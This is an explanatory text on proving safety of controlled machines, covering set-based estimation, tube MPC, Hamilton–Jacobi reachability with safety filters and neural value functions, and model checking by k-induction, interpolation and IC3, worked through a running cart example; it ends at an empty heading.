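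A controller often needs a single estimate, but a set of possible states doesn't indicate which state is most likely. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* describes a method that computes a guaranteed set and then picks a best estimate within it.

### Where the intersection adds slack

When the state has several variables, measuring one of them limits the state to a *strip*, the region between two parallel planes. The program intersects this strip with the predicted set, and the amount of slack this adds depends on the shape it uses to store the predicted set.

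An *ellipsoid* cut by a strip has flat faces, so the program encloses the result in a new ellipsoid.

A *zonotope* is symmetric about its centre, but a strip usually cuts it unevenly. The usual remedy is to blend the prediction and the reading. For the cart, a blend with weight λ on the reading has half-width 0.28(1 − λ) + 0.15λ, which is never below 0.15. After the reading of 0.4, the zonotope method returns 0.25 to 0.55 at best, which is ten times as wide as the true interval. With more variables, the program chooses the blend that gives the smallest volume or the shortest generators.

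*Constrained zonotopes* represent the intersection exactly. Each reading adds an equation and a coefficient for the sensor error, so the description grows until the program has to simplify it, which makes the set larger than necessary. Cong and colleagues avoid this growth by recomputing the set from a fixed number of recent readings.

An *interval contractor* stores a box and uses each equation to narrow one variable at a time. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 10, and a sensor shows that x + y is between 3 and 4. Since y can't be negative, x is at most 4, and likewise for y. The box shrinks from an area of 100 to 16, but the consistent states fill only 3.5 of that. Splitting the box removes more of the inconsistent states but leaves more boxes to track.

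Holzinger and Althoff ran 14 methods on an oscillator and on chains of connected water tanks. The table shows four of them. The numbers give the average side length of a box around the estimated set, relative to the best method on that problem:

| Method | Oscillator, mildly nonlinear | Oscillator, strongly nonlinear | 6 tanks | 30 tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoids (ESO-E) | 1.00 | failed | 4.12 | failed |
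| Zonotopes, smallest volume (VolMin-B) | 3.04 | 1.05 | 2.12 | 4.39 |
| Constrained zonotopes (CZN-B) | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.88 | failed |
| Intervals (pDTDI) | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only three of the 14 methods completed all 100 steps with 30 tanks, although sensors measured 21 of the 30 water levels. In several of the failures, the set grew until it included negative water levels, where the outflow formula is undefined. VolMin-B completed the run but took 1.3 seconds per step, too slow for readings that arrived every half-second. The interval method took 0.33 seconds. Measuring set size by boxes favours interval methods. When size was measured by average width in random directions, the three methods that completed the run were within 8% of each other, and on six tanks the interval method's sets were 36% wider than the best method's. Holzinger and Althoff also used one compromise setting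 for all methods on each problem, so tuning each method separately could change the ranking.

### Directions that no sensor sees

A sensor can limit the uncertainty in a variable that it doesn't measure directly. If a vehicle's position sensor is accurate to 0.15 metres, two readings one second apart determine its average speed to within 0.3 metres per second. With only a speed sensor accurate to 0.1 metres per second, the uncertainty in position grows by up to 0.1 metres every second and can reach 60 metres after ten minutes, however often the sensor reports.

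A linear system is *observable* if a few error-free readings would determine its whole state. Cong and colleagues proved that for such a system, recent readings alone keep the set of possible states bounded, and derived an explicit limit on its diameter. The limit is large when the readings barely distinguish some states from others. If a system isn't observable, uncertainty in the hidden directions evolves as though there were no sensor. This uncertainty stays bounded if the system makes errors in those directions die out, a property called *detectability*. The unstable cart would lack this property if it had no position sensor.

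### Shrinking the set of possible models

The same method works for unknown coefficients in the model. Suppose the cart's coefficient a is between 1.15 and 1.25, and its position is measured exactly. The cart is at 1, the push is −0.3, and the next position is 0.99. Since the gust was at most 0.1, a must lie between 1.19 and 1.39. Combining this with the earlier range leaves 1.19 to 1.25, so the half-width of the range falls from 0.05 to 0.03. A measurement near the top of the ridge would have given almost no information about a, because a multiplies the position, which is close to zero there.

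Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, give a recursion that shows how this narrows the tube. For the cart, with the feedback gain adjusted so that the factor on the error is 0.5 for the middle value of a, it becomes

next s = (0.5 + η)s + 0.1 + η|z|,

where s is the half-width of the tube, η is the half-width of the coefficient and z is the planned position. The coefficient's uncertainty enters twice, because it weakens the feedback and also acts as a disturbance. If the planned position stays at 0.5, the tube settles at 0.28 for η = 0.05, 0.24 for η = 0.03 and 0.20 for a perfectly known coefficient.

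When a model has several unknown coefficients, each reading can add faces to the set of possible models. Petrenz and colleagues enclose the set in a cube and find its size by solving two small optimisation problems per coefficient. Their controller for a mass on a spring reduced the cost of the motion to 140, from 159 with an earlier adaptive controller. The improvement came from terminal conditions learned on previous runs, not from shrinking the set of models, which both controllers do.

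Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, more directly test the effect of learning. At each step, their controller discards every model that would require a disturbance larger than the assumed bound. It then recomputes the feedback gain, the tube and the terminal set. Most earlier adaptive controllers needed one gain that stabilises every possible model, but this controller's gain only has to stabilise its current estimate. If the updated problem has no solution, the controller goes back to its previous estimate, for which a valid plan still exists.

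In a simulation of a system with two variables and three uncertain coefficients, the tube was already smaller after one step, and the terminal set grew as the set of models shrank. The state approached its target faster than with a standard controller whose tube has a fixed shape, and the total cost was lower. Even with learning turned off, the new controller's tube was smaller than the standard one, because that controller accounts only for the disturbances and model errors possible in the states the system could reach over the next few steps. However, the new method takes more computation, and the description of the model set may grow until the program has to stop updating it.

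### Planning before the readings arrive

A measurement shrinks the set of possible states only after it arrives. When a planner looks five steps ahead, the cart has yet to take the next five readings, so the plan has to be safe for every value they might have. If the planner ignores these future readings, its predicted half-width reaches 1.12 at step five, and the proof covers only seven steps from a reading of 0 with the control switched off.

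The planner can do better by deciding in advance how the cart will respond to readings. Whatever a future reading turns out to be, it will give an estimate within 0.15 of the true position. Suppose the cart applies the planned push minus 1.2 times the difference between the estimated and planned positions. The feedback cancels everything except the estimation error and the latest gust, so the tube's half-width is 1.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.28 at every step. With exact measurements, the same gain gave a half-width of 0.1.

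The correction also uses some of the available push. If the estimate is more than 0.13 from the predicted position, the controller can move it to within 0.13, and the estimate will still be within 0.15 of the true position. With this limit, the correction never exceeds 1.2 × 0.13 = 0.156, which leaves 0.144 of the push for the plan.

*A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (Lorenzetti and Pavone, 2019) generalises this idea to linear systems with several variables. The method treats the estimation error and the deviation of the estimate from the plan as one system and computes an invariant set for it. Tightening the limits by this set gives a plan that holds for all allowed disturbances and sensor errors. The planning problem is no larger than it would be with perfect measurements, but the tube has a constant size, so it doesn't shrink after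 an unusually informative reading.

A planner can't rely on future measurements to reduce uncertainty. Petrenz and colleagues use the current range of coefficients for the whole predicted path, even though later measurements will probably narrow it. Their recursive feasibility proof relies on each new range lying inside the previous one.

The estimate may also move in a way the plan did not predict. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes*, extend their controller to systems with only partial measurements, and learn the model and the starting state together. In their simulation, the first new reading moved the state estimate outside the set the planner had computed for it one step earlier. The true state stayed within a separate outer tube that allows for estimation errors. The adaptive controller performed better than the version without learning, but only after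 it had gathered enough data.

### Empty sets, outliers and wrong bounds

If the cart's predicted interval is −0.28 to 0.28 and the sensor reads 0.5, no position fits both. An empty intersection proves that at least one assumption is false, but not whether it is the sensor bound, the gust bound, the model or the starting set. The set will stay empty in every later step, so the machine should switch to a backup controller or restart the estimate from a wider set. An over-approximation can hide the problem because it may still overlap the strip when the exact set does not.

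Cong and colleagues give an example in which only the starting set is wrong. The true state starts between −1 and 1, but the engineer assumes 0 to 2, and the first reading rules out every state in the assumed range. In a Kalman filter, the effect of such a mistake would gradually fade under standard conditions. To get the same property, they compute the observable part of the state from recent readings, without using the assumed starting set.

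Sensors also occasionally produce *outliers*, readings far outside their normal error. Suppose five sensors, each accurate to within 0.15, give the cart's position as 0.42, 0.47, 0.50, 0.55 and 1.30. No position fits all five. A *relaxed intersection* keeps every position that fits all but a chosen number of readings. Allowing one outlier leaves the positions from 0.40 to 0.57.

This tolerance makes the estimate less precise when all the sensors work. If the last reading had been 0.58, the ordinary intersection would have been 0.43 to 0.57 and the relaxed one 0.40 to 0.62. The guarantee now also depends on there being at most one outlier.

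A wrong bound is most dangerous when it never produces an empty set. Suppose the engineer assumes the cart's sensor has an error of at most 0.15, but it always reads 0.2 too low. In still air, the computed interval excludes the true position from the first reading onwards. The interval soon settles at 0.05 to 0.35 below the true position, and every prediction overlaps the next reading, so the intersection is never empty. The engineer can find such an error only by comparing the sensor with an independent, more accurate instrument.

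A wrong bound can do more lasting damage to a set of models. In the coefficient example, suppose the true value of a is 1.2 and a gust of 0.14 exceeds the assumed limit of 0.1. The reading then leaves only values between 1.24 and 1.25, which looks like a precise measurement. Later readings can't restore the true value, because the set of models only shrinks. A strong gust in the opposite direction may empty the set and expose the error, but until then the planner computes its tube from a set that excludes the true model.

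## Working backward from the unsafe states: Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The methods so far predict where the machine could go from its present state. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead works backward from the unsafe states to find every state from which a worst-case disturbance can force the machine into danger, whatever the controller does. From any other state, some control strategy keeps the machine safe for the whole horizon. The method separates the two sets of states by treating control and disturbance as opponents in a game.

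### The backward reachable set

The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which the disturbance can force the system into an unsafe state within the horizon. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is in the set because no braking can stop it in time.

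Many papers call this set a backward reachable *tube*, and use "set" only for the states that lead to danger exactly at the end of the horizon. A safety proof needs the tube because it covers the whole horizon. Otherwise, a vehicle could pass through an obstacle, come out before the horizon ended, and count as safe.

Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* uses an object that moves to the right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at speeds of up to 1. If an obstacle extends 2 units above and below the object's path, the object needs 2 units of time to clear it. The backward reachable set is therefore the obstacle plus a triangle that extends 2 units in front of it. Extending the horizon beyond 2 units of time does not enlarge this set.

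Forward sets can't determine whether a safe control exists. A forward set that allows every control will include the obstacle even if a good controller would steer around it. Keeping only the states that the object reaches under every control also fails, because each point of the obstacle may be avoidable by some control even when no single control avoids them all. Mitchell proved that only the backward set for the whole horizon always gives the right answer.

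### The cart, worked backward

In the scalar example, next x = 1.2x + u + w, with pushes u of at most 0.3 and gusts w of at most 0.1. The cart is safe now if |x| ≤ 2. It can stay safe for one more step if some push keeps its next position within 2 under the worst gust. The best push is 0.3 towards the top and the worst gust is 0.1 away from it, so the condition is 1.2|x| − 0.3 + 0.1 ≤ 2, or |x| ≤ 1.83.

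The same step then applies to the new boundary. If b is the boundary for k steps, the boundary for k + 1 steps is (b + 0.2)/1.2. A cart at exactly 1 can just hold its position, so b = 1 stays the same, and the distance from b to 1 shrinks by a factor of 1.2 each time. The positions that are safe for k more steps are therefore

|x| ≤ 1 + (1/1.2)^k.

| Steps | Furthest position that is still safe | Half-width of the forward set, no control |
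|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 2.60 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 18.7 |
| 40 | 1.001 | 734 |

The forward set grows without limit because it includes everywhere gusts could carry an unsteered cart. The backward calculation uses the best push at every step, and within 1 of the top that push can hold the cart against the slope and the worst gust. Feedback also kept the planning tubes bounded, but the engineer had to choose a correction rule first. The backward calculation finds the best control and the largest set of positions from which that control can guarantee safety.

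Numerical errors also shrink in the backward calculation, because each step divides them by 1.2, the factor by which errors grow going forward. If a program placed the boundary 0.01 too far in at every step, the boundary would settle at 0.94 instead of 1.

### The value function and its equation

In continuous time the dynamics are x′ = f(x, u, d), where x′ is the rate of change of the state x, u is the control and d is the disturbance. The engineer describes the unsafe states by a function g(x) that is positive outside them and zero or negative inside. The usual choice is the distance to the boundary of the unsafe set, taken as negative inside the set. For the cart, g(x) = 2 − |x|.

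The *value function* V(x, τ) is the smallest value that g takes over the next τ units of time, starting from x, when the control makes this minimum as large as possible and the disturbance makes it as small as possible. The backward reachable set is the set of states with V ≤ 0. In the step-by-step example, a cart further than 1 from the top has V = 1 − 1.2^k(|x| − 1) for k steps. At |x| = 1.5, V is 0.14 for three steps and −0.04 for four, so the gusts can force the cart out of the safe range on the fourth step.

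Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that V solves the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*. With τ as the time remaining, it is

∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}, where H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d),

starting from V(x, 0) = g(x). The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable. Its product with f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and H, the *Hamiltonian*, is that rate under the best control and the worst disturbance. If H is negative, a longer horizon lowers V. If H is positive, the system can move away from danger, but the minimum with 0 leaves V unchanged, because moving away later doesn't erase an earlier close approach.

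A continuous version of the cart follows x′ = 0.2x + u + w. To the right of the ridge, V starts as 2 − x, so its gradient is −1 and H = 0.2 − 0.2x. H is negative only beyond x = 1, the same boundary as before. In general, V can have kinks, where it has no gradient. The theorem therefore refers to the *viscosity solution*, a generalised solution that is unique and equals the value of the game.

The answer also depends on whether the disturbance can respond to the control. Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance depend on the control up to and including the present moment, but not on future control. Real gusts don't react to steering, but a worst-case proof has to cover the gust that is worst for the control in use. This rule gives the disturbance a slight advantage, which can enlarge the unsafe set but never shrink it. The CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, notes that the advantage disappears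 when control and disturbance enter the dynamics separately, as they do for the cart. It matters when they are multiplied, as in x′ = ud. If u and d can each be either −1 or 1, whichever is chosen second determines which way the system moves.

### Using the value function as a safety filter

A *safety filter* lets another controller run the machine and overrides it only when necessary. That controller can be a person or an unverified neural network. While V is positive, the filter accepts any control, and at the boundary it applies the control that maximises H. Bansal and Tomlin (2020) note in *DeepReach* that this keeps the system safe if it starts outside the backward reachable set.

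A digital filter acts at intervals, so it has to intervene slightly earlier. For the cart, it checks that the worst-case next position is within 1 of the top. When the cart is no more than 0.5 from the top, every allowed push passes this check. At 0.8, the cart must push towards the top by at least 0.06, and at 1 it must use the full 0.3.

The filter should use the boundary for an unlimited horizon, because a boundary for a fixed number of steps could let the cart into the same dead ends that frequent replanning can.

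### Solving the equation on a grid

The standard program works as follows:

1. Place a grid over the state space and set V = g at every point.
2. Estimate the gradient of V at each point from neighbouring values.
3. Find the best control and the worst disturbance for that gradient, and compute H.
4. Add min{0, H} times a short time step to V.
5. Repeat until the horizon is covered or V stops changing.

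The grid stays fixed and can represent a set of any shape, so there is no wrapping effect. Errors come from the grid's finite spacing. Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a problem with two aircraft, one of which tries to get too close to the other. The computed boundary was off by about one grid cell at worst and by less than 3% of a cell on average. However, they warn that the error "may be of either sign", so the computed unsafe set can leave out unsafe states. Grid methods from viability theory, a related branch of mathematics, can guarantee an over-approximation of the unsafe set, but they locate its boundary less precisely.

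They also tried the method on about 1,600 examples from air traffic data for northern California and Nevada, where two aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart. It caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need 10¹², or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues found four or five variables slow but feasible. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) put the present limit at six. Faster hardware helps with small problems, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a robot's graphics processor. But each additional variable still multiplies the work by about 100.

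### Splitting a large problem into small ones

Sometimes a change of coordinates reduces the number of state variables enough. Two aircraft have six state variables between them, but a collision depends only on three, the two coordinates of their relative position and their relative heading.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, review several ways to split the dynamics into smaller parts. If a six-variable system separates into two parts with three variables each, the grids need two million points instead of 10¹². Some systems can be split exactly even when the parts share state variables or controls, and researchers have computed reachable sets this way for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. When no exact split exists, each part can treat the variables it lacks as disturbances. The computed set then contains every unsafe state but may also include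 some safe ones. For linear systems, V at a single state can be computed without a grid by solving the optimisation problem in the generalised Hopf formula.

### Neural value functions

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Training needs no solved examples. The program draws random states and times, computes the network's derivatives, and penalises the *residual*, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. A second penalty makes the network match g when no time remains, because otherwise a constant function could also satisfy the equation. Training starts with no time remaining and gradually extends to longer horizons.

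Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions inside the network because the more common ReLU networks consist of flat pieces and represent gradients poorly. They solved a nine-variable collision problem with three vehicles and a ten-variable driving problem. The amount of computation depends on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of variables. But training can be difficult, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes hybrids that add estimates of V from short-horizon planning. Jang and Xiao report that training takes minutes to hours for each arrangement of obstacles.

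A small average residual does not make the network safe to use, because its errors can lie on either side of the true boundary. Jang and Xiao proved that, for problems without disturbances, even a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere and has the right starting values can be above the true V, though never below it. Such a function can classify unsafe states as safe.

The remedy is to ensure that V errs only by being too low. If V never exceeds g, and ∂V/∂τ never exceeds H, then V is nowhere above the true value function, and every state it classifies as safe is safe. Such a function is a *subsolution*. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) meets the first condition by construction, since its network can only subtract from g. Training then aims to keep ∂V/∂τ below H by a margin ε. An exact solution with this margin would lie at most ετ below the true V. Training also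 needs terms that penalize excessive caution. Without them, the network classified every state as unsafe.

They used the learned functions as safety filters in simulation and compared how often the vehicles collided:

| Problem | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, direct pursuit | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, learned opponent | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
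| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

In the aircraft tests, every run began in a state that a grid solution had confirmed as safe, so an accurate filter could have prevented those collisions. In the other two tests, collisions may have been unavoidable from some starting states. ConDR's advantage doesn't come just from adding a margin to the unsafe set. On the three-variable problem, raising DeepReach's threshold could also eliminate collisions, but the filter then had to intervene at least 60% more often.

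The margin also covers model error if the error changes H by at most ε. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the other aircraft slower than the model assumed, collision rates stayed steady until the mismatch was about as large as ε. With learned dynamics, the program has to use an estimate of H, so the guarantee needs a proven bound on the estimate's error.

### Checking a learned value function

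Even with one-sided training, ConDR violated the subsolution conditions at 1% to 3% of sampled states. A proof requires a bound on the violation at every state. If V never exceeds g, and ∂V/∂τ exceeds H by at most δ, then V is at most δT too high over a horizon T. The engineer can correct for this by treating every state with V ≤ δT as unsafe.

This correction grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially, but it is an error in V, not in position. How far it moves the boundary depends on the slope of V at the boundary. For the cart at ten steps, V falls by 6.2 per unit of distance, so an error of 0.1 in V moves the boundary by 0.016. The same error could move the boundary much farther where V is nearly flat.

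Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, obtain such a bound with an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a state and time at which the residual exceeds the limit. If it finds one, the network trains further around that point. If it proves there is none, the bound holds everywhere. They tested the method on an object with a position and a speed, using a network with 16 neurons. The solver took 23 minutes to certify that the total error in V was at most 0.3, and the best bound they reached, 0.243, took a further 92 minutes to verify. They say the solver limits the method to small networks.

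Better search can extend this. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024) reports verified value functions for all nine control tasks in a new benchmark.

For larger networks, sampling gives a probabilistic guarantee. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random starting states from the region the network calls safe, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the failures k. The unsafe fraction of the region is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

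Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the unsafe fraction were exactly ε. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so the chance of an unrepresentative sample is negligible. With no failures, certifying 99.999% of the region at that confidence takes about 3.7 million runs.

Allowing a few failures can enlarge the certified region. For the three vehicles, lowering the guaranteed level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the region's volume from 0.56 to 0.81. As with conformal calibration, the guarantee holds only if the machine's starting states are drawn in the same way as the samples. The simulations also had no disturbance, so each starting state needed only one run. With gusts, one safe run would not show that a starting state is safe under the worst gusts.

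### When to work forward instead

Backward calculation suits unstable systems like the cart, but it can fail on strongly contracting ones. If each forward step halves the distance between states, each backward step doubles it, and numerical errors grow with it. Mitchell analysed a digital circuit in which backward errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more in a very short time. Researchers had already verified the same circuit using forward reachability, which worked because the contraction quickly removed numerical errors.

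The backward calculation also has to start again whenever the unsafe states change, such as when an obstacle moves. A forward set remains valid, so the engineer only has to repeat the safety test. Jang and Xiao reduce this recalculation by using one network for many arrangements of obstacles. They cap g at a constant, which leaves the safe set unchanged but means that only obstacles within a fixed distance of the robot can affect V. The network therefore takes only the robot's surroundings as input, and preparing it for a new scene takes milliseconds. They extended the method to a quadrotor with ten variables, where it had far fewer collisions than the methods they compared it with.

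The safe set also depends on the disturbance bound. If the cart's gusts could reach 0.2 instead of 0.1, the boundary would settle at 0.5 instead of 1, and a filter built for the weaker gusts would let the cart go twice as far out as is safe. With gusts of up to 0.3, the safe set shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.27 at 11 steps and is empty at 12, so no controller can guarantee 12 safe steps from any position. A bound that is too cautious can therefore leave no safe states. Mitchell and colleagues note that excess caution often comes from the game letting an unknown but constant quantity, such as a vehicle's mass, change to whatever value is worst at each moment.

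A controller can refine the disturbance bound during operation instead of relying on a guess. Bansal and colleagues describe a safety filter that starts with a cautious estimate of the disturbance, updates it from flight data, and takes over when new measurements make that estimate doubtful. With this filter, a quadrotor learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, and retreated safely when the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance. The filter's guarantees combine worst-case and probabilistic analysis, because no finite amount of flight data can rule out a stronger gust in the future.

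## Proving safety for all time by induction

The backward calculation needs many steps to approach the cart's safe set, |x| ≤ 1. But an engineer who already has this set can confirm it in one step, by showing that no allowed gust can carry the cart out of it. By induction, a cart that starts inside then stays inside forever. The proof takes the same amount of work however long the cart operates.

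### Inductive sets

A set of states is an *inductive invariant* if it contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and contains every state that the system can reach in one step from inside the set.

In the scalar example with the feedback rule u = −0.7x, limited to pushes of 0.3, the whole safe range |x| ≤ 2 is not inductive. At x = 2 the cart pushes back with 0.3, and an outward gust of 0.1 carries it to 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.2. The smaller set |x| ≤ 1 is inductive, because the worst next position from x = 1 is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1, and the worst next position is closer to the top when the cart starts closer to it. Every half-width from 0.2 to 1 also gives an inductive set, and 0.2 gives the minimal robust invariant set from the tube method.

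A stronger claim can be easier to prove by induction because it lets each step assume more about the present state.

Bradley (2013) points out in *Incremental, Inductive Model Checking* that a failed induction does not show that the system is unsafe. The cart, for example, never reaches x = 2 if it starts at 0. A state like this, which satisfies the claim but has a successor that does not, is called a *counterexample to induction*, and the system may never reach it. To rule it out, the engineer has to *strengthen* the claim.

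Bradley's *Understanding IC3* shows two ways to do this with small programs. One program starts with x = 1 and y = 1, and repeatedly adds 1 to x and the old x to y. The claim that y is always at least 1 fails the induction because it doesn't rule out x = −1. But "x is never negative" is inductive by itself, and once the engineer has proved it, the claim about y follows. In the other program, x and y both become x + y at each step. Neither "x is at least 0" nor "y is at least 1" is inductive alone, but the two together are. Proving one small fact after another is usually easier, but sometimes the engineer has to find several facts at once.

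Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all its reachable states. The difficulty is finding one with a description short enough to write down and check.

### Bounded model checking

Hardware designers have automated this search further than anyone else. The state of a digital circuit is a list of bits, and in *model checking*, a program decides whether the circuit can reach a bad state. Most modern model checkers rely on a *SAT solver*, a program that finds true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist.

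*Bounded model checking* writes out k copies of the circuit's transition rule and uses the solver to search for a run that begins in a starting state and is in a bad state after k steps. If the solver finds one, the values it returns describe the faulty run step by step. If it finds none, the program increases k.

Searching for a safety violation within k steps is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none only proves safety up to k steps. It becomes a full proof when k reaches the number of steps needed to get to the most distant reachable state. That number is often too large to search. For example, a 64-bit counter takes about 18 billion billion steps to pass through all its values.

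### k-induction

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, turned bounded searches into proofs for all time. Their method, *k-induction*, has two parts:

- The *base case* checks that the first k states of every run are good.
- The *step case* checks that any k good states in a row lead to another good state, wherever the row begins.

Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0 and cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its circuit also has rules for the three values it never reaches: 5 leads to 6, 6 leads to 7, and 7 stays at 7. No state leads to 5. The bad state is 7.

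| k | Row of k good states that leads to 7 | Step case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | fails |
| 2 | 5, 6 | fails |
| 3 | none, because nothing leads to 5 | succeeds |

The first three states are 0, 1 and 2, so the base case holds for k = 3 and the counter is safe forever. The rows that made the step case fail at k = 1 and k = 2 were *spurious* counterexamples. Their transitions are real, but the counter can never reach the state where they begin. An engineer who noticed that the counter never exceeds 4 could have proved safety with ordinary induction.

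A small change to the circuit makes the method fail. If 5 can either move to 6 or stay at 5, the row 5, 5, 5, …, 6 leads to 7 for every k. Sheeran and colleagues therefore only consider paths on which no state repeats. This is sound because the shortest path to a bad state never visits the same state twice. With this restriction, k = 3 works again, and the method is guaranteed to finish for any circuit because a path without repeats cannot be longer than the number of states.

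The restriction adds a lot of work for the solver on long paths, because it has to compare every pair of states. A path of 100 states requires 4,950 comparisons. The necessary k can also be enormous, though Sheeran and colleagues were somewhat surprised that most of the circuits they had tried needed only a small k.

No k is large enough for the cart. A cart at 1.19 can stay within 2 for nine steps of outward gusts and then leave on the tenth, so k = 10 fails. Any larger k fails in the same way from a starting point closer to 1. Forbidding repeated positions does not help because the positions on this path are all different. The proof needs the stronger claim |x| ≤ 1.

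*Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (Rocha, Ismail and colleagues, 2015) describes a software tool that combines k-induction with linear inequalities about a C program's variables, inferred by a separate analysis. The tool solved more problems with the inequalities than without them.

### Interpolation

*Interpolation*, which Kenneth McMillan applied to model checking in 2003, builds an invariant out of failed searches for a bug. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) give the procedure:

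1. Let Q be the set of starting states.
2. Ask the solver for a path of at most k steps from Q to a bad state.
3. If there is none, extract an *interpolant* from the solver's proof. This is a set that contains every successor of Q but no state that can reach a bad state in the remaining k − 1 steps.
4. If the interpolant adds nothing to Q, then Q is an inductive invariant and the proof is complete. Otherwise, add it to Q and return to the second step.
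5. If the solver does find a path, the bug is real as long as Q still contains only starting states. Otherwise the path may be spurious, so increase k and begin again.

Suppose the solver always returns the loosest possible interpolant for the original counter. At k = 1, the interpolant excludes only 7, so Q grows to include 6, and the next search finds the spurious path from 6 to 7. At k = 2, it excludes 6 and 7, and the next search finds a path from 5. At k = 3, it excludes 5, 6 and 7. Q then contains 0 to 4, and every transition from these states stays in Q. A tighter interpolant could have ended the search at k = 1, so the method's speed depends partly on which proof the solver finds.

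### IC3, step by step

k-induction and interpolation both give the solver long formulas that describe many steps at once. *IC3*, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, asks a great many small questions about single steps instead. It also goes by the name *property-directed reachability*.

The program keeps a sequence of sets called *frames*. Frame 0 contains the starting states. Frame i contains every state that the circuit can reach in at most i steps, and usually others as well. Each frame contains the one before it, and every successor of a state in one frame is in the next. The program then works as follows:

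1. Ask whether any state in the last frame leads to a bad state.
2. If some state s does, try to exclude it from that frame. This is possible if s is not a starting state and no other state in the previous frame leads to s.
3. If a state t in the previous frame does lead to s, exclude t first, which may mean going back another frame. If this chain reaches a starting state, it is a real bug.
4. Before excluding a state, drop as many details from its description as possible, so that a single *lemma* excludes many similar states. The solver checks that the lemma still holds.
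5. When no state in the last frame leads to a bad state, add a new frame and copy forward every lemma that still holds there.
6. If two neighbouring frames become equal, stop. That frame leads only to itself, so it is an inductive invariant.

In the counter, frame 1 begins as everything except 7. State 6 leads to 7, but 0 does not lead to 6, so the program can exclude 6. In binary, 6 is 110 and 7 is 111, and dropping the last bit gives the lemma "the first two bits are not both 1". The program adds frame 2 and finds 6 there again. This time it cannot exclude 6 immediately, because 5 is still in frame 1 and leads to 6. It excludes 5 (101) from frame 1 with the lemma "the first and last bits are not both 1", then excludes 6 from frame 2. The lemma about 5 also holds in frame 2. Both frames now contain exactly 0 to 4, so the proof is complete.

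The program may drop too many details. From frame 0 it could also have learned "the first bit is 0", which is true for three steps and false once the counter reaches 4. Such a lemma stays in the early frames, and the program has to find a better one later. A frame without bad states therefore proves nothing about the distant future, as *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) emphasises, and the proof needs two equal frames.

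The final invariant also serves as a certificate that an independent program can check, so nobody has to trust the model checker. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, report results from a contest that required such certificates in its main circuit track. The organisers selected 330 problems after removing those that every tool solved within ten seconds. The winner, rIC3, solved 274 of them within an hour each, proving 175 circuits safe and finding bugs in 99. Checking rejected 9 of the 992 safety certificates submitted in the circuit tracks. It took 33 hours to check all the answers in those tracks, compared with 900 hours to produce them.

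### Invariant sets for continuous states

The backward calculation can also find an invariant set for continuous states, such as the positions of a cart, which a SAT solver cannot list. If the boundary of the remaining set stops moving, that set is the largest invariant set.

However, the boundary may never stop moving. The cart's boundary keeps approaching 1 without reaching it, so every set along the way still contains states that will eventually fail. The engineer can instead guess a set slightly inside the limit and test it. A half-width of 0.95 passes because the worst next position is 0.94, which is still inside the set.

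The engineer can also work outward, starting with a small invariant set and repeatedly adding every state from which some control is certain to bring the system into the current set. Each enlarged set is also invariant, so the engineer can stop after any round. For the cart, the half-width grows from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.54 in the first three rounds, and reaches 0.87 after ten. With several variables, each round can add faces to the set, so both methods become slow long before they converge.

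### Barrier certificates

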